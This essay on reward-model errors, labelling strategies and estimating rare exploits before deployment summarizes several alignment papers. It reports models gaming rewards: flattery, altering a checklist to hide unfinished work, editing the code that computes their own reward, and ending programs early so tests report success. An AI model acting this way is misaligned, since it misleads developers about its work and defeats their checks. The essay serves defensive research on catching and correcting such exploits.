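The second response has the same error but is very unlikely to appear among the labelled samples. It still occurs about 3,000 times in a billion deployed responses, so a developer who labels only 1,000 samples will probably learn about it from users.

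Fresh samples are less likely to correct underrating than overrating. The base model would have produced the third response about ten times in 1,000 samples, enough to correct its score. After training on the wrong score, the policy hardly ever produces that response, so it is unlikely to be sampled and labeled in further rounds.

Nothing is lost in the third row, because the other responses are just as good. But a response with a base probability of 1% might be 0.4 better than the rest while the reward model scores it as 0.4 worse. Training would raise its probability to 36% if the scores were correct, but the wrong scores lower it to 0.02%, and the next 1,000 samples then have only a 17% chance of including it.

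### What 1,000 labels can reveal

If a response has base probability p and the developer labels n samples, an overrated response appears about once when n · p · exp(e/β) = 1. The smallest error likely to show up is therefore about

e = β · log(1/(n·p))

With 1,000 labels and β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.69 for a response with base probability 10⁻⁶ and 1.38 for one with base probability 10⁻⁹. If both the true rewards and the scores lie between 0 and 1, no error can reach 1.38. At this β, 1,000 samples from the policy will therefore rarely reveal any error on the rarer response. Using ten times as many labels lowers the threshold by only 0.23.

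Correction can also stop before the whole error is removed. If three labels reduce the error in the first row only from 0.8 to 0.4, the factor drops from 2,981 to 55, and the response has only a 5% chance of appearing in the next 1,000 samples. The remaining error may then go uncorrected for many rounds.

It does little harm while β stays at 0.1. If the developer halves β to 0.05, the factor for an error of 0.4 goes back up to 2,981. The factor for an error of 0.8 becomes 8.9 million, which raises the response with base probability 10⁻⁹ to 0.9% of the policy's output. The response with base probability 10⁻⁶ would make up 90% of the output if nobody had corrected its reward error.

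Resetting the reference model has the same effect, because the exponents of two successive runs at β = 0.1 with the same reward model add up to the exponent of a single run at β = 0.05. A gap that was harmless during the last labelling round can therefore become harmful later, even if the reward model hasn't changed. A new labelling round at the lower β would probably reveal it.

All these figures describe the exact optimum, which a real run may not reach because training can directly reinforce an overrated response only after sampling it. Low coverage can keep training from finding an exploit, just as it can keep training from finding a good proof. This protection is weaker if the exploit resembles more common responses that the reward model also overrates, because reinforcing those responses can make the exploit more likely through the shared weights.

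### What coverage preference training needs

Song and colleagues ask how well a fixed set of judged responses must cover the responses a policy might produce. In their analysis, the judged responses come from the base model. They compare training that uses a separate reward model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fits the policy directly to judged pairs. The reward a DPO policy implies for a response is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

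DPO needs *global coverage*, which means that no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the base model does. This includes policies that always give the same response, so every possible response, even nonsense, must have a probability of at least 1/C under the base model. For long texts, C would have to be extremely large.

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the base model produces only two. Suppose the DPO policy's implied reward is 0.01 too low for both. With β = 0.1, their combined probability is then exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, instead of 100%, and the other 9.5% goes to the third response. The data contain no judgement of that response, so this policy can still fit the data almost perfectly. But the policy's KL divergence from the base model is infinite, so its regularized reward is minus infinity.

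This shows that such a policy is compatible with the data, not that DPO training will produce it. A softmax model never gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. At a base probability of 10⁻⁹, the response would add only about 0.17 to the KL penalty. The greater danger is that the response's quality is unknown.

Training with a separate reward model has a weaker requirement, called *local coverage*, because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If every score lies between −R′ and R′, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most 2R′/β. Otherwise, the base model itself would do better on the regularized objective. Theorem 4.2 of the paper then limits the shortfall from the optimal policy to about

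C_local · √ε

Here ε is the reward model's mean squared error on base-model responses, and C_local is the largest probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) among policies within that KL limit.

That ratio can still be very large. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. If the base model gives a response with probability 10⁻⁹, a policy that gives it half the time makes it 500 million times as likely but has a KL divergence of only 9.7. An error of 0.8 on that response adds less than a billionth to ε, so a low average error on base-model samples doesn't rule it out. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow exponentially large ratios, so they assume that C_local is reasonably small.

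With fresh labels, the labelled responses no longer come only from the base model. If half of them come from the current policy, no response can be more than twice as likely under that policy as in the labelled data. This guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the samples, and the next update changes that policy, which favours small updates between labelling rounds. Song and colleagues leave the analysis of fresh preference labels to future work.

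They do test what fresh samples can achieve without labels. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures that penalty on new responses from the current policy. They trained Pythia models to summarize posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
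| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The unlabelled samples kept the policy closer to the responses that the judgements covered, and the summaries improved. But these samples can't correct a wrong preference. In a second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially scored 8.10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It scored 7.75 when trained with DPO and 8.09 when trained with HyPO instead.

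Labels can also correct the scores of unsampled responses if the reward model generalizes well. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the rewards of the first two responses determine the third. For instance, if the first two are worth 0.2 and 0.5, the third must be worth 0.8. But if the third response is a trick that only appears to continue the trend, the same extrapolation causes the reward model to overrate it.

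### Best-of-N with a flawed reward model

A developer can also use a reward model through best-of-N, without training the policy. If a bad response outscores everything else and has a base probability of 0.0001, best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. Increasing N therefore has much the same effect as lowering β.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the trade-off. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on base-model responses, and let C be the average of π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from a target policy π\*. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward relative to π\* is at most about

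C/N + ε·√N

The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as the base model does, so the mean squared error can be up to N times as large on the responses it returns as on the base model's. The table uses C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| N | Missing good responses | Reward-model error | Total |
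|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues prove that the growing second term actually occurs for some reward models, and that no selection method that uses only the base model's samples, their probabilities and their scores can always do better than ¼ · √(C·ε²). Beyond that limit, a developer needs a more accurate reward model, because more computation with the old one doesn't help.

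Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. It aims to sample from

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β}

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, where every other response scores the same, an error of 0.8 at β = 0.1 multiplies a rare response's probability by 9 instead of 2,981. The comparison isn't quite fair, because β sets the strength of a different penalty here. A response that really deserves its high score also gains only a factor of 9.

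To produce a response, the algorithm first estimates λ from N base samples. It then draws more samples and accepts each with probability proportional to the last factor in the formula. For a fixed β, increasing N can't push the result below a guaranteed level, and with the best β, the algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant.

In the experiments, best-of-N chose among 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K was 5.6% lower than the base model's, while the pessimistic method's was 0.9% higher. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N improved accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, slightly more than the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the pessimistic results use the best β for each case.

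Neither method adds labels, and pessimism worsens the problem of underrated responses. In the example, a response underrated by 0.8 scores below λ and gets a probability of exactly zero. Samples from this distribution could never correct that response's score, so the distribution suits deployment better than label collection.

### Choosing labels from a fixed dataset

In many projects, judging responses takes far more resources than generating them. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva, 2026) studies how to choose which entries in a fixed dataset should get reward labels over repeated rounds. The dataset records situations and actions from tasks such as navigation. The experiments don't use language models, but the theory separates two sources of error that also arise in language-model training.

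They prove that the learned policy's shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the recorded data, so no choice of which entries to label can reduce it or make up for situations missing from the data. The second depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the situations the best policy would visit, and well-chosen labels reduce it.

*SURE* collects one label at a time. After each label, it refits the reward model, learns a new policy from the record and looks for an entry to label next that is both uncertain and likely to lead to valuable situations. It uses both criteria because choosing by uncertainty alone could waste labels on situations no good policy would reach, while choosing by predicted value alone could repeat the reward model's current mistakes. In the paper's experiments, SURE used only a few of the reward labels and performed almost as well as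 training with all of them.

Zhang and colleagues' reward model is deliberately pessimistic: it subtracts a margin from each predicted reward, and the margin is larger where there are few relevant labels. Under their assumptions, with high probability, none of the resulting scores exceeds the true reward. The remaining errors are underestimates, which can make the policy miss good responses but don't give it inflated scores to exploit. But a policy trained on these scores avoids unfamiliar responses, so SURE can't rely on the policy's own behaviour to supply the next label.

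XPO, the active-exploration algorithm described earlier, instead favours responses that could be informative. A developer can use both approaches, with optimistic scores to decide what to label and pessimistic scores to decide what to deploy.

### Exploits that had to be made likely first

Exploits that are too rare to sample are hard to study as well as to fix. In two studies, Anthropic researchers got around this by first making the exploit more likely.

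In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a task where it could edit the code that computed its own reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%). A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts, so its true probability could be as high as about 0.003%. Even at that rate, only about one in 4,200 groups of eight responses would contain the exploit, so ordinary reinforcement learning would rarely have had an exploit to reinforce.

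In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about particular exploits, either through synthetic training documents or in the prompt. One exploit ends a program early so that the testing software reports success. They then trained the model on real programming tasks where these exploits worked, and it learned to use them.

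In the first study, practice on easier exploits raised the probability of a harder one. In the second, the model was told about the exploit before it had to find it. Neither study measures how often exploits would arise without such help, but they show that an exploit's probability can change greatly between labelling rounds, because new training documents or an easier flawed task may have made it familiar to the model.

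How an error is corrected also depends on where the score comes from. A reward model can learn from a label that a flattering but empty answer is bad. But if a program passes unit tests by exploiting a flaw in them, the developer has to fix the tests, or the same exploit will get full marks again.

### Estimating rare outputs before deployment

A developer who has the exact text of an exploit can use the model's log-probabilities to compute its probability after a given prompt in one pass through the network, without sampling. Exploits that can take many forms and prompts that nobody has tried are harder cases.

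Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the second case. For each test prompt, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a response shows the behaviour in question. They then extrapolate how large this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much bigger set. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that

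log(−log Q(n)) falls in a straight line as log n grows

They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds an elicitation probability of 0.00001%, and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.03%. Then −log Q has fallen from 16 to 8, so each tenfold increase in n halves it. The forecast is 1.8% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13.5% for the worst in 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts and one response to each would probably have found nothing.

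Many unremarkable prompts can also add up to a serious risk. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one response shows the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts. They also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should generate test prompts on a fixed budget. The choice was right 63% of the time overall, and 79% when it made more than a hundredfold difference.

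The simulated deployments had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, and both sets came from the same distribution. Real users may change their prompts after learning what works. The experiments covered harmful instructions and misaligned multiple-choice answers, so it isn't known how well the method would forecast reward-model exploits.

Another approach, *importance sampling*, deliberately makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested it on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random prompts make a chosen token the model's most probable next token. They measured the true probabilities with about four billion prompts per model and prompt type, and these lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could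 run the model only 65,536 times.

The correction uses the same weights as learning from a changed sampler. Suppose an exploit occurs once in a million samples, and a changed distribution raises its rate to 10%, with each sample containing the exploit weighted by 0.00001. About 100 of 1,000 samples from the changed distribution will contain the exploit, and the weighted estimate of its original probability will be close to one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million samples for the same precision.

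Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, but it has to find examples of the event, so it works only as well as the search does. They also tried a method that needs no examples. It splits the network's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, turning 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

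Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a failed search often produces an estimate of exactly zero. Their method moves toward the rare event in stages. If an activation has a 10% chance of reaching each of six levels after reaching the previous one, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This avoids many zero estimates but relies on an approximate model of how activations are distributed.

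The best estimator also depends on which error is worse. Wu and Hilton's loss function assigns a loss of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The recombination method can do better under such a loss because it tends to overestimate. When the loss penalized both errors about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and practically tied on the two-layer model. For a catastrophic exploit, a developer might reasonably prefer an overestimate.

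These two studies concern single tokens from small models that always pick their top choice, which is far from estimating how often a large model will write an exploit in some unknown form. Importance sampling is already useful, though, because the developer can send the examples it finds to the judges. The developer should give those examples full weight when refitting the reward model, because the tiny weights that correct the probability estimate would cancel most of the examples' effect on it.

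### Labels the policy would not supply

Correcting different errors requires labels from different sources. The table shows the expected number of appearances of two misjudged responses from the earlier example among 1,000 labelled responses.

| Source of the 1,000 labelled responses | Overrated by 0.8, base probability 10⁻⁹ | Underrated by 0.8, base probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, β = 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
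| Base model | 0.000001 | 10 |
| Separate policy trained to the optimum at β = 0.05 | 9 | 0.000001 |
| Highest-scoring 1,000 of a million from the current policy | 3 | 0 |

Labeling more samples from the current policy is an inefficient way to correct either error, because on average the overrated response appears about once in 335,000 samples and the underrated one about once in 295,000. Continuing to label some base-model responses is an efficient way to find underrated ones that used to be common, but it does almost nothing to help correct a rare exploit.

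The reward model ranks overrated responses highly, so a developer can look for them by generating a million responses, scoring them all automatically and having people judge only the top 1,000. In the example, this has a 95% chance of catching the exploit. The same selection makes best-of-N risky in deployment, but here a person sees the result before any user does. In practice, good responses also score highly and may crowd the exploit out of the top 1,000.

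A separate policy with a weaker KL penalty can serve the same purpose, as long as nobody deploys it. The figure of nine in the table applies only if this policy's training reaches the optimum, which may not happen if the policy never samples the exploit either. Choosing a varied subset to label, as RepExp does, reduces the number of labels, but the exploit must still be in the pool.

People can label a response without waiting for a model to happen to sample it. They can write an exploit, collect one from an incident, or add a hint to the prompt that makes a model produce one more often. If a hint raises an exploit's probability from one in a billion to 10%, ten responses sampled with the hint will contain one example on average. Judges should then rate the response as an answer to the original prompt, without the hint, because that is the score the reward model needs to correct. This works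 only for exploits that somebody has thought of or that resemble known ones.

Leaving a gap unlabelled is reasonable only if the exploit stays rare under deployment conditions. If the reward model overrates an exploit by 0.8 and β = 0.1, the exploit's base probability must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to keep its expected number of occurrences in a billion responses below 0.01. No practical number of clean samples can establish that the probability is that low. Even if it is, the developer has to check again after lowering β, resetting the reference model, adding best-of-N or training on text that describes the exploit.
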